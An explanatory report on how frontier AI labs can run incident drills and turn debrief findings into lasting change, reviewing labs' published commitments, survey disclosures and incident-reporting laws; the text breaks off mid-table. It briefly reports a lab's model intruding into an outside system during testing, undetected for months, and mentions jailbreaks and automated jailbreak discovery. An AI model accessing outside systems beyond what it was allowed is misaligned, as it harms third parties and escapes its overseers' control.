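# Turning AI lab incident drills into durable organizational learning

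## Drills, debriefs and lessons: the basic ideas

A drill is a planned rehearsal of an emergency. It gives the people who would respond some practice and their organization a chance to find faults in its plans while they are still easy to fix. Armies, airlines, hospitals and fire services have long experience with drills and with debriefs, the structured conversations afterwards about what happened, why, and what to change. Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are newer to both practices, and some of the emergencies they need to rehearse are also new.

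In an invented example, an AI lab's security team rehearses the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The person running the drill announces that an employee's account is sending weight files to an outside server. The engineer on call wants to cut off the account, but the team learns that only two managers have the authority to do that, and neither is ever on call. Someone enters this in the after-action report, the written record of a drill's findings and the changes agreed, and everyone in the room thinks it should be fixed. A year later, the lab repeats the drill with a partly new team, which gets stuck at the same point.

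NATO's *Lessons Learned Handbook* (2022) distinguishes between a lesson identified and a lesson learned. A lesson identified is, roughly, a problem or good practice that someone has noticed and written down but that has not yet changed anything. It becomes a lesson learned once it has led to a change and the change has worked in a later test or a real incident. The invented lab identified the same lesson twice without turning it into a lesson learned.

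NATO defines a lesson identified more strictly than this. Analysis must first have established the finding's root cause, a remedy and the authority who should order the remedy, so the lab's entry would count only as an "observation." NATO is looser about validation, a check that the remedy worked, which it asks for only "when necessary." That seems too lenient for a lab, because nobody uses emergency permissions between emergencies, so nobody would discover a faulty fix until the next emergency.

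### Three types of incident

Three types of incident recur in AI labs' writing about emergencies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier policy in which Anthropic promised procedures and exercises for a model reaching a dangerous level of capability, a security incident involving model weights, and severe vulnerabilities in a model already in use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared labs' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found the same concerns in those of other labs.

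Weight theft is the hardest of these to undo. A developer can restrict a model that runs on its own servers, but it has little or no such power over a model whose weights are public (Tech Policy Press, 2024). The same must be true of a thief's private copy, so a fast response is most useful before the copying finishes.

Staff testing a model may find signs of a dangerous capability, such as the ability to give real help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. This kind of incident has no attacker and perhaps no alarm. Staff have to decide whether the evidence is good enough to pause training or hold back a release, probably while colleagues disagree about what the tests mean. A drill for this mostly lets them practice judging the evidence and settling who has the authority to act on it.

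In a deployment incident, a model that the public or business customers already use causes harm or starts to. The lab can block particular users, limit how often anyone may query the model, switch off a feature, forbid some uses, or withdraw the model altogether. In a mild real case from 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering and agreeable, according to the company's answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices.

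The three kinds of incident overlap, since a stolen model can go on to cause the harms of a bad release. A model that breaks into outside systems while its developer is still testing it doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The three are still a reasonable set to rehearse, because together they involve security staff, researchers and product teams.

### Kinds of drill

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario without operating real systems. The US government held its first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident in 2024. The four-hour exercise included officials from OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies. One benefit, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), was that the companies and CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, worked out whom to contact in each other's organizations. Useful results like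 this are typical of tabletop exercises and require little more than conversation.

The organizers of a drill move it along with injects, pieces of news that force a decision. In an exercise described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants first dealt with criminals who were exploiting a fictional government-backed model. The organizers then introduced an equally capable rival model whose weights anyone could download. This removed whatever leverage the participants had found in the first round.

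In a live drill, people use the real tools and channels and exercise their real authority, with safeguards against real harm. As an intermediate step, a lab can test a single capability, such as rolling a model back to an earlier version, without rehearsing the rest of the response. It can also have the real on-call crew work on a replica of the system, which is close to what the US military calls virtual simulation, where real people operate simulated equipment.

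The format of a drill determines which faults it can reveal. If the invented lab had held a tabletop exercise, the engineer might well have said "I'd revoke the account," and the group would have accepted her answer and moved on, whereas in a live drill she would have tried to revoke it and failed.

### From an event to a lasting change

Seven things have to go right before a drill makes an organization better at responding. Each can go wrong in a different way, and the invented lab could have failed at any of them.

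1. Something relevant happens in the drill. If the script simply assumes that the on-call engineer can cut off access, the gap never shows.
2. Someone notices it. Suppose one of the two managers happens to be at her desk and revokes the account within four minutes. The drill looks like a success, and nobody asks what would have happened at night.
3. The group explains it correctly. The report blames the engineer for being slow to call a manager, and the lab sends him on a course. The actual cause was that nobody had reviewed the permissions since the lab moved its weights to a new storage system.
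4. Someone makes a change. The finding becomes a ticket with no owner and no deadline, and nine months later somebody closes it in a clean-up.
5. Someone tests the change. The lab gives on-call staff the permission, but using it requires a hardware key, and the key is in a locked office.
6. The lesson reaches other teams. The staff who run the lab's public service have the same gap in their own system and never hear about the drill.
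7. The change survives time and turnover. A reorganization creates a new on-call group without the permission, and the people who would have spotted this have left.

The middle of this chain follows NATO's procedure: observe, analyze, decide, implement and validate, and share. NATO's process formally ends with sharing, though the handbook advises staff to review best practices regularly because they go out of date. A lab should treat the chain's last link as part of the work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends regular tabletop exercises so that staff remember the emergency protocols and the lessons of earlier close calls.

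Real organizations have experienced several of these breaks and tried to prevent them. A company can miss an incident even when it is looking hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of test records missed a January intrusion into an outside system by one of the company's models, and staff found it only in August. The US health agency AHRQ's debriefing guide, *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, includes a method for formally changing the existing plan, so that findings are not just discussed. CISA went further and began turning lessons from its series of AI exercises with companies into a playbook for handling AI security incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records that the second exercise tested a draft. Lessons can also fail to reach other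 organizations. *Why Are Lessons Not Learned* (Garcia de Paredes, 2020) describes military organizations that each have their own software for lessons and often cannot exchange entries because they lack a common data standard, so staff end up cutting and pasting.

A good debrief is not enough. Suppose that each of the seven links holds four times in five, independently of the others. Only about one finding in five would get through all of them (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). A perfect debrief, in which the participants notice everything and explain it correctly, would raise that to about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The four-in-five figure is made up, and in practice the links are surely not independent, since a lab that neglects its tickets probably neglects retesting too. But the general point does not depend on the exact numbers.

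Some breaks are also easier to see than others. An unfinished change leaves an open ticket that anyone can count, while a problem that nobody noticed leaves no record. A lab that judges itself by the share of tickets it has closed is measuring the link that is easiest to measure, and it can raise that share by writing fewer tickets.

### Where the debrief came from

The modern debrief began in the US Army in the 1970s as the after-action review. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) traces it to one method that the Army admired and another that it had come to regard as a failure.

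The admired method came from S. L. A. Marshall, an Army historian in the Second World War. He could not reconstruct battles from official records, so he held group interviews with the soldiers who had fought, as soon as the fighting was over. By the end of the war he and his colleagues had held more than 2,000 of these interviews in Europe alone. The failed method was the "performance critique" that followed training exercises. Umpires decided who had won a mock battle by weighing factors such as the attackers' numbers, speed and noise. Well after the battle ended, the senior umpire lectured the troops on their mistakes. The soldiers resented these lectures and often did not believe them.

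Better debriefs became possible once the Army had a way of knowing who had shot whom in an exercise. In a system the Army fielded in 1973, every soldier wore a number on his helmet and had a telescope on his rifle. To hit an opponent, he read the number through the telescope, fired a blank and called the number out to a controller, who passed it to the controller on the other side. During early trials of such systems, soldiers began meeting on their own initiative to work out what had happened. Army researchers built the after-action review around that kind of discussion. A trainer from outside the unit leads the review by asking questions, and the soldiers work out for themselves what happened, why, and how to do better.

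Debriefing then spread to other fields. *Debriefs* (Allen, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2018) describes its use in aviation, as part of the training that teaches flight crews to work together, and in medicine, which borrowed from both aviation and the military. Medical teams debrief after simulated emergencies and on real wards. Fire crews debrief too. These sessions go by several names, including huddle, hot wash and post mortem, and range in formality from a structured form after a patient's fall to a chat among firefighters after a call.

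In a live drill at an AI lab, computer logs can serve the same purpose as the Army's helmet numbers, because they record who tried to revoke which access and when. A tabletop exercise produces no such record, so whoever runs it has to judge whether the plan would have worked, much as the Army's old umpires did.

### How to read an effect size

Studies of training and debriefing often report their results as an effect size, written *d*. It is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results spread around the average:

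*d* = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

Suppose teams that don't debrief take 40 minutes on average to cut off a thief's access, teams that do debrief take 34, and the standard deviation is 12 minutes. Then *d* is 6/12, or 0.5. If the times follow a bell curve, about 69% of the debriefed teams are faster than the average team in the other group. If *d* were zero, 50% would be. By a common convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

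Because *d* has no units, a researcher can combine a study that timed people in minutes with another that scored them on a checklist. Pooled analyses of many studies (meta-analyses) depend on this. But *d* alone doesn't show how much a gain matters in practice. If the teams in the example had been more alike, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes, the same six-minute gain would have given a *d* of 1.0. *d* also doesn't show whether six minutes would have stopped the theft, or whether the gain was still there a year later.

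### What kind of evidence there is

The best evidence concerns the debrief itself. Several meta-analyses of comparisons, many of them from medicine and the military, favor holding a debrief over not holding one. But Allen and colleagues note that most of this work examines whether debriefs are effective and which features make them so. A lab can learn a good deal from it about noticing and explaining, but much less about whether a team that was not in the room will act differently next year. The evidence on the later links comes from handbooks such as NATO's, which record what experienced staff think works, and from reports by practitioners such as Garcia de Paredes. These sources deserve attention, but they don't measure whether the practices they describe work.

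Most existing work on AI companies in particular consists of proposals. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, finds that existing models of incident response do not fit the risks specific to frontier AI. It calls for exercises on model theft and for empirical studies of response playbooks before companies adopt them widely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise notes gaps in putting incident response into practice. The CISA and RAND exercises did take place, but they focused on how governments and companies deal with an AI crisis and were not designed to show whether a lab learns from its own drills.

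No one appears to have published a study of drills inside a frontier AI lab as of early December 2026, and there is little information about whether the drills happen. In the Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2026 index, only the Chinese company Z.ai reported a full live drill in the past twelve months. OpenAI and Anthropic chose "Other," which does not mean that they held none. In the previous year's survey (Future of Life Institute, 2025), none of the three companies that responded selected the live drill option. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams work through scenarios. The spokesperson gave no results, and Anthropic declined to comment.

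For now, a lab has to rely on evidence from other fields, some of which will apply better than the rest. Findings about how people talk after a stressful event probably apply well, since they have held up in settings as different as cockpits and hospital wards. It is riskier to rely on findings about how long a skill lasts, because a rifle squad can repeat much the same exercise for years, while engineers who rehearse a theft of model weights this spring may be working with different systems and colleagues by next spring.

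## What frontier labs have promised and what they disclose

Nobody has published a study of drills inside a frontier lab, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies write about themselves. A company can promise to hold drills, describe its emergency plan, or report that it has held a drill. Only a report of a drill is direct evidence that anyone has practiced, and even that is of little use without some account of the findings.

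### Promises to hold drills

Anthropic promised to run incident exercises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, it promised to develop internal procedures for incidents and added: "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." The scenarios were the three types of incident described earlier, with a little more detail. For a dangerous capability, Anthropic would prepare to pause training. For a deployed model, it would prepare for severe jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards) and emergencies that it could handle only by restricting access.

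Anthropic promised exercises for specific scenarios but did not state how often it would hold them, who would take part, or what would happen to the findings. It could arguably have kept the promise by holding a single two-hour tabletop exercise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, does not include the promise. Its governance section has eight items, on matters such as anonymous reporting by staff and an outside review about once a year, but nothing there or elsewhere in the policy concerns incident procedures or exercises. The nearest thing is a process for handling staff reports that the company has broken the policy. Anthropic promises to investigate these reports promptly, correct any breaches it confirms, document its findings and update the board every quarter. A lab could follow up the findings of a drill in much the same way, but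 Anthropic's commitment covers only breaches of the policy.

The item probably disappeared in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has the same main sections as version 3.4, and the changelog entries for the versions in between describe fairly small changes unrelated to exercises. The February entry records only a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to a separate explanation.

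The rewrite may have removed part of the reason for the promise. Under version 2.2, if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic would restrict the model's use, stop training comparable models and, in the extreme case, delete the weights. The company also promised to prepare its staff for possible pauses. In version 3.4, it commits to delaying development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has a clear lead, though it may still choose to pause at other times. A drill built around an automatic pause would no longer match the policy. This explains the loss of only that scenario, however, because weight theft and jailbreaks are still possible.

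The promise may also have moved to Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, which sets out how the company will comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such details. In its announcement, Anthropic said that the framework covers the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The announcement doesn't mention exercises, but such a short summary would probably omit them even if the framework included them. We can therefore conclude that the voluntary policy no longer contains the promise, but not that Anthropic has stopped holding exercises or withdrawn the promise everywhere.

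The Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic (2026) last updated in October, is a public list of goals that includes stronger security across the company, automated investigation of attacks, and centralized records of all critical AI development work. None of the public goals is an incident drill. Anthropic redacts the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers, and shares the full text with all full-time employees, so the redacted part could include a goal about drills.

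*Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic's archive of former goals, mentions "red-teaming exercises," in which people or software play the attacker to find weaknesses. These differ from incident drills. The exercises tested Anthropic's arguments that its models are safe. In a related project, the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with the outsiders who compete for its bug bounties. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons. This is useful evidence about how to find holes in a safeguard, but it doesn't show whether staff would respond well after someone had used one.

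The roadmap offers a good model for a promise about drills. Its goals have target dates, and Anthropic logs when it meets, changes or drops one. For instance, when it moved the deadline for a security research project from May to September 2026, it published the new date and the reason. A lab could just as easily publish a goal of holding two live drills a year and retesting every corrective action within three months, since neither number would help a thief.

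OpenAI's early promise, unlike Anthropic's, specified a frequency. The company's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for safety drills at least once a year. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 provides for an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with a retrospective "if needed."

The words "if needed" leave a lot to the judgment of whoever closes the incident. Staff are least likely to see a need for a retrospective when the response went well, but it may have gone well by luck, for example because the right manager happened to be at her desk. There is a reasonable case for some discretion, since a company with many small incidents would waste time on a full retrospective for each. A simple rule would be to hold one whenever staff activate the response plan, however well things turned out.

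### Who can give the order

A response plan is only useful if somebody has the authority to carry it out. The Future of Life Institute concluded in its July 2026 index that companies had been publishing fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes didn't make clear who had the authority to decide. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The institute urged OpenAI to end its leaders' ability to override the company's Safety Advisory Group. It found no procedure at xAI linking a breached risk threshold to a decision about deployment. It credited Meta with a more detailed framework, and asked for measurable thresholds and a way to audit them.

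These are judgments about published documents, and a company may have clear internal rules that it has never published. A lab could settle much of this in an afternoon with a tabletop exercise. The organizer could say that it is three in the morning, the chief executive is on a plane, and a model is helping someone plan an attack, then ask who can switch the model off. If two people name themselves, or nobody does, the lab has found a problem it can fix with a one-page decision.

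Companies also differ on when they would tell a government. The institute's survey asked whether they had a written policy of notifying outside authorities if tests showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk, even if the company never released the model. OpenAI said it had no such policy, while Z.ai said its policy requires it to notify a regulator. Google DeepMind quoted its Frontier Safety Framework, in which it "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. An earlier review, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

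A voluntary aim gives staff some idea of what their company wants, but somebody still has to decide during the emergency whether the risk is "material" and which agency to call. That decision is worth rehearsing because people may well disagree about it, especially if a call could delay a product launch.

### What companies report having done

The most direct public evidence on drills comes from another question in the same survey. The Future of Life Institute asked which of these parts of an emergency response each company had in place:

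- the ability to return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, successfully tested in the past year
- the ability to tighten safeguards or restrict particular capabilities worldwide, such as web browsing, also successfully tested in the past year
- at least one "full live emergency response drill/simulation" in the past 12 months
- a written response plan with a threshold for activating it, a named incident commander (the person with authority to direct the response) and a round-the-clock duty roster
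- a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at the relevant government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats

Companies could also choose "None of the above" or "Other."

Z.ai ticked all five. The question didn't require a date, a scenario, a list of participants or a finding, and Z.ai gave none. "Drill/simulation" is also a vague term. One company might count an unannounced night-time test with the real on-call crew, while another might count a simulation in which nobody touched a working system.

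Z.ai's place at the top of this list is surprising because it has no published safety framework and its overall grade in the index was D-minus, although the institute credited it with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure." Chinese policy may be one influence. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending the country's four-phase emergency system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI. A company in that setting may have more reason to organize drills, or at least more reason to report them, and the tick alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

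OpenAI chose "Other" and wrote a long answer. It said it could roll back models and restrict their functions, and cited the GPT-4o rollback as an example. It also described formal plans, escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations. It did not mention any drills.

In the same answer, OpenAI says it has "integrated lessons learned into our formal plans." That is a real step, but the answer gives no evidence that the revised plans worked better in a later test or incident. The identical sentence had already appeared in the institute's November 2025 review. It may have been true both times, but repeating it doesn't show whether OpenAI learned anything in between.

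Anthropic also chose "Other" and referred the institute to three sources: its Responsible Scaling Policy, its Frontier Compliance Framework and its online transparency hub. The current policy has no item on exercises. On the hub, Anthropic describes an emergency alerting system through which staff can report potentially harmful uses of its services, and protocols for responding to publicly reported acts of violence or terrorism. Under these protocols, staff check whether Claude models produced harmful material connected with the attack, follow the news for details such as the attacker's identity, and coordinate with other companies. The hub doesn't mention rehearsing the system or the protocols. Of the three sources, only the compliance framework could contain an answer to the question about drills.

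Google DeepMind and Meta answered other parts of the survey but left this question blank. The remaining four companies in the index, xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not return the survey. Of the nine companies, one reported a drill, two gave answers that don't settle the matter, and six gave no answer. The survey therefore doesn't show whether those last eight hold emergency drills.

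OpenAI's survey answer did not mention drills, but it can't safely be read as a "no." In October 2026, a spokesperson told Axios that the company holds "preparedness exercises." OpenAI either started them after it completed the survey or was already holding them and didn't mention them.

Curi's Axios report is weak evidence about the drills that matter most here, because it focused on "day after" planning for the political fallout companies might face after an AI disaster, including a public revolt against the industry. Such planning is sensible, since a badly handled statement could make an emergency worse. But executives who rehearse what to tell Congress won't discover that the on-call engineer lacks permission to cut off an account. OpenAI's "preparedness exercises" might cover both kinds of problem or only one, and the spokesperson's statement doesn't make clear which.

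A lab that holds drills has legitimate reasons not to discuss them publicly. A detailed after-action report would show a thief where the defenses are weak. Plaintiffs could also use it as proof that the company knew about a fault and had not yet fixed it. A lab that holds no drills has even more reason to stay quiet, so outsiders cannot tell from silence whether a lab holds them.

Most of these worries apply to a drill's details and barely to the fact that it took place. A lab could publish the date, the general scenario type, whether the drill was a tabletop exercise or live, and whether the on-call staff knew it was coming. It could also publish how many corrective actions the drill produced and how many of those had passed a later test. The last number would be the most informative because it is the only one that helps show whether the organization changed. No company in the survey published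 a similar figure.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules now deal with incidents at frontier labs: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. All three mainly cover disclosing risks and reporting incidents, and none appears to require a company to rehearse its response.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify and respond to "critical safety incidents." They must report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

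The law counts unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft, as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A lab that discovers a theft while the copying is still going on may therefore have no duty to report it under this part of the law. Anthropic's own policy proposal (2026) includes stolen weights in its definition.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish their safety plans, but it sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours after the company determines that one has occurred.

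The European rules go into more detail about what happens after an incident. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Companies that sign the voluntary Code of Practice accept deadlines for a first report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline covers the theft of model weights, even if no one has been hurt. The Code also asks for an analysis of the incident's root cause, which is in effect part of a debrief, but it requires nothing equivalent after a drill.

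A company can still treat drills as part of compliance. METR (2025) wrote an example safety framework, based mainly on the Code, that includes a section on readiness for serious incidents. A lab that adopted a similar framework could put a drill schedule in that section.

In California, a large developer can make a voluntary promise enforceable by including it in the framework it publishes under SB 53. If it then fails to comply with that framework, it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If it makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. In December 2025, Anthropic praised the law because it "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later." That is true only of commitments in the legal framework. Anthropic's promise to run exercises was in its voluntary policy, and it seems to have dropped out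 about two months after the announcement without its own changelog entry.

But a company that can be fined for missing a promised drill has a reason not to promise one, or to promise something so vague that it could hardly break the promise. Regulators could avoid this by requiring every large developer to hold drills and report a few basic facts about them, so that a company would gain nothing by leaving drills out of its framework.

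Even without such a requirement, labs can practice meeting the reporting deadlines. Suppose security staff notice on a Friday evening that someone may have copied part of a model's weights. Somebody has to decide whether this is a serious breach, when the company became aware of it, and which governments to tell, probably before the engineers know how much was copied. If the lawyers responsible for those decisions have never taken part in a drill, they will have to learn how to make them while a five-day deadline is running.

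## Planning a drill and deciding what to measure

A planner should decide what people need to do in a drill before inventing a story for it. The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP), the US government's standard method for emergency exercises, follows this order. In the *HSEEP manual* (2020), senior leaders set priorities using risk assessments and earlier findings, and planners turn those priorities into objectives. According to HSEEP's *Developing Exercise Evaluation Guides*, the planning team then uses a list of critical tasks to write the scenario and discussion questions. A planner who starts with an exciting story about a theft may end up with a drill that doesn't require anyone to perform the task the lab is worried about.

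### Objectives

An objective should describe an observable act, specifically enough that two observers of the same drill would agree on whether it happened. "Improve readiness for weight theft" is too vague. A better objective is "The on-call engineer cuts off the suspect account within 15 minutes of the first alert, using only her night-time permissions", which specifies the person, the act, the deadline and the conditions.

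A drill usually needs only one to three objectives. TRTR's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program HSEEP Training Course* (2024) advises planners to limit the number so that they can write a reasonable scenario and run it. Chambers, Khan and colleagues' *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (2025) reviewed 15 studies and found support for choosing one primary aim, since several aims can conflict, though most of the exercises had several. Training and testing conflict especially often. If a facilitator explains the reporting rules to a confused lawyer, the lawyer learns them, but the lab can no longer find out whether the lawyer already knew them.

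Earlier drills are a good source of objectives. Dausey's 2007 study of 31 tabletop exercises recommended building exercises around problems that earlier exercises had exposed, such as confusion about roles, rather than around scenarios. A lab holding its first drill can use its real incidents and near misses instead.

### Tabletop, partial or live

A tabletop exercise works well when a drill is mainly meant to test a decision. It is also the only practical way to rehearse some events, such as a model helping with a biological attack. The questions put to participants should be narrow. Chambers and colleagues recommend asking about decisions at a specific time, such as whether to close schools at this point in an outbreak. A lab should likewise ask "Do we withdraw the model now?" rather than "How would you handle this?", because people tend to answer the second question by describing the plan.

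Drills of a single function, such as a model rollback or a night-time page to the on-call crew, take little enough effort to hold often, and they expose small faults before those faults spoil a larger drill. A live drill of the whole response is worth the extra effort when the objective depends on several teams handing work to each other.

Live drills can expose flaws in emergency plans, as Google's Disaster Recovery Testing program (DiRT) shows. Engineers responsible for keeping Google's services reliable founded DiRT in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an insider account in Communications of the ACM, describes a simulated earthquake in which the organizers shut down a data center and disconnected Google's headquarters. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over on-call work, but redirecting alerts to them required a system that the drill had taken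 offline. A system for tracking approvals kept working, but the only people who could approve anything or change the list of approvers were at headquarters.

A tabletop exercise would probably have missed these faults. Some faults appear only after the organization has fixed an earlier one. In Google's first DiRT drill, exactly one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people found the plan, and Google learned that the line could hold only 40 callers.

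Some hospitals hold drills on working wards for much the same reason. A team on the ward may find that the cupboard is locked or that the emergency phone number has changed, whereas in a training center it uses equipment that the trainers have laid out.

The research evidence is less encouraging than Google's stories. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave the exercises their lowest rating for identifying key gaps. Some of the countries reported that joint exercises had improved their response to the 2009 flu pandemic, but this was their own assessment. Chambers and colleagues report gains in participants' knowledge and confidence, but only six of the 15 studies they reviewed gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. They also say that few studies have examined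 performance in real emergencies. One obstacle to such research, according to *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems' Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, is that large emergencies are too rare to supply much data.

Most of the exercises that Chambers and colleagues examined were tabletop exercises, so we can't learn much about live drills from their findings. Google's account covers live drills, but it is a collection of memorable cases with no count of the faults the drills missed. It is good evidence that a live drill can expose broken permissions and hidden dependencies, though poor evidence of how often that happens. These faults come from complicated software and unclear authority, which AI labs also have.

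A lab could sensibly start with a tabletop exercise to settle who decides, then run partial drills of the main controls, and then a live drill. *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* notes a common recommendation to hold tabletop exercises before more complicated ones. Google also started small, with tests that individual teams wrote for their own services. Some early tests weren't very useful, but they got the teams involved.

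### Whether to warn people

An announced drill is safer and easier to staff, and participants can read the plan beforehand, which helps if the aim is to teach it. But a warning ruins a test of whether anyone notices an alert on a Sunday night, because everyone will be watching the dashboard.

Surprise drills also carry risks. Staff who believe that an employee is stealing model weights may accuse an innocent colleague, call the police or warn customers. If surprise drills are frequent, staff could also come to assume that a real alert is a drill.

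A lab can avoid much of this by announcing that a drill will happen within a period of several weeks, while keeping the day and the scenario secret. Once somebody has recognized the problem and raised the alarm, the lab can tell responders that they are in a drill, because from then on it is testing response rather than detection. For a lab's first live drill, I expect the warning to do little harm, since the team will probably find plenty of faults anyway.

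Keeping the scenario secret matters even when everyone knows the date. US nuclear plants must hold an exercise every two years in front of inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026) allows the regulator to request a repeat if the plant recently practiced much of the same scenario with the same people.

### Who takes part

For each decision in the drill, the planner should write down who would make it in a real emergency and invite that person. A drill on the theft of model weights might include the on-call engineer, the incident commander, the executive who can shut down a service, a lawyer who can decide whether the law requires a report, and whoever would write the public statement. Chambers and colleagues found that when relevant people were missing, participants made wrong assumptions about their roles and capabilities.

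Executives are the people most likely to be too busy to attend a drill. If one doesn't come, the organizer usually has to play the part, and answers immediately and says yes. The drill then leaves out the forty minutes it might take to reach the real executive and the argument about whether to take a profitable model offline.

Google, on the other hand, deliberately keeps leaders and experts out of some tests to see whether everyone else can manage. A lab can use both approaches if it plans the absence. In one drill, the executive attends and makes the hard decision. In another, the script makes her unreachable, and her deputy has to find out whether he really has the authority to act. If she skips a drill for a meeting, the lab tests neither her decision nor her deputy's authority.

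Executives can also make other participants cautious. Chambers and colleagues describe one study that recommended small groups of people with similar responsibility, because some participants are less comfortable making mistakes in front of certain colleagues. Another study found that separating people by role made some questions harder to answer. A lab often needs to know whether a junior researcher will tell an executive to stop a launch, so it should keep both people together for that decision and ask the executive to speak last.

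Night and weekend staff need their own drills, because a drill on a weekday afternoon tests the people who have the most help available. If the lab can't run the whole drill at night, it can at least run the first hour, when staff have to recognize the problem and reach someone with authority.

### Controllers, observers and stop rules

Controllers run the drill. They deliver the injects, play outsiders such as a journalist or a regulator, and keep everyone safe. Observers, whom HSEEP calls evaluators, write down what people do. Neither group should take part in the response, and the participants shouldn't see the script. NASEMSO's *Discussion-Based Exercise Controller/Evaluator Handbook*, a template for this kind of exercise, is only for controllers and evaluators because it contains information about the scenario.

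Controllers often know the right answer and want the drill to go well, so they are tempted to help, for example by asking an engineer, "Have you checked the other access key?" Inspectors at nuclear plants look for this kind of prompting because it can hide a weakness that the plant then fails to correct. If a controller has to give a hint to keep the drill going, the controller should record the hint and the time, and the observer should count the prompted action as a failure.

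A script can also guarantee success. If the team learns from the first inject that someone is stealing the weights, nobody has to recognize the theft. If the attacker waits while the team argues, delay has no consequences. The NRC reviews scenarios before its inspected exercises to check that they give the plant real opportunities to demonstrate key skills (*Exercise Evaluation–Scenario Review*, 2026). A lab can ask someone outside the planning team to do the same. The reviewer should be able to point to at least one way for the team to fail each objective, and to an inject that shows the result. For example, if nobody cuts off access by a certain time, the copying finishes.

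Live drills need stop rules, which state when a controller must end or pause the drill. DiRT has caused accidental outages and sometimes lost Google revenue, even though a technical team reviews every test and each one comes with a plan for undoing it. A central command center monitors the tests and can reverse them. An AI lab could stop a drill if:

- a real incident begins
- real users lose service for longer than an agreed limit
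- someone is about to do something irreversible, such as deleting data or sending a real report to a regulator
- a participant appears to be in distress or faces a false accusation

Any participant should be able to stop the drill with an agreed phrase. Once participants know it is a drill, every message should include the word "drill". A separate crew should keep watching for real attacks, since a drill would be a good time for a thief to strike. The lab should never use real weights as bait, because a dummy file with the same size and permissions tests the same controls.

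Google sensibly lets teams "prefail" a test that their system would obviously fail, accepting the failure to avoid a pointless outage. Teams must still take the test to pass. A lab team that knows its rollback tool is broken could likewise record a failure and spend the day fixing the tool.

### What to record

The basic record of a drill is a list of events with exact times. Computer logs and chat messages supply many of them, and observers add what people say and decide. The list should also include what each person believed at the time, as in this invented drill:

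| Time | Event | What people believed |
|---|---|---|
| 22:00 | Copying starts and an alert appears on the security dashboard | Nobody has noticed |
| 22:09 | The on-call engineer opens the alert | The engineer thinks it may be a routine backup |
| 22:16 | The engineer calls the incident commander | Both suspect a theft |
| 22:31 | The incident commander declares a serious incident | Both are confident that it is a theft |
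| 22:34 | The engineer revokes the account, but the copying continues through a second access key | Both think the copying has stopped |
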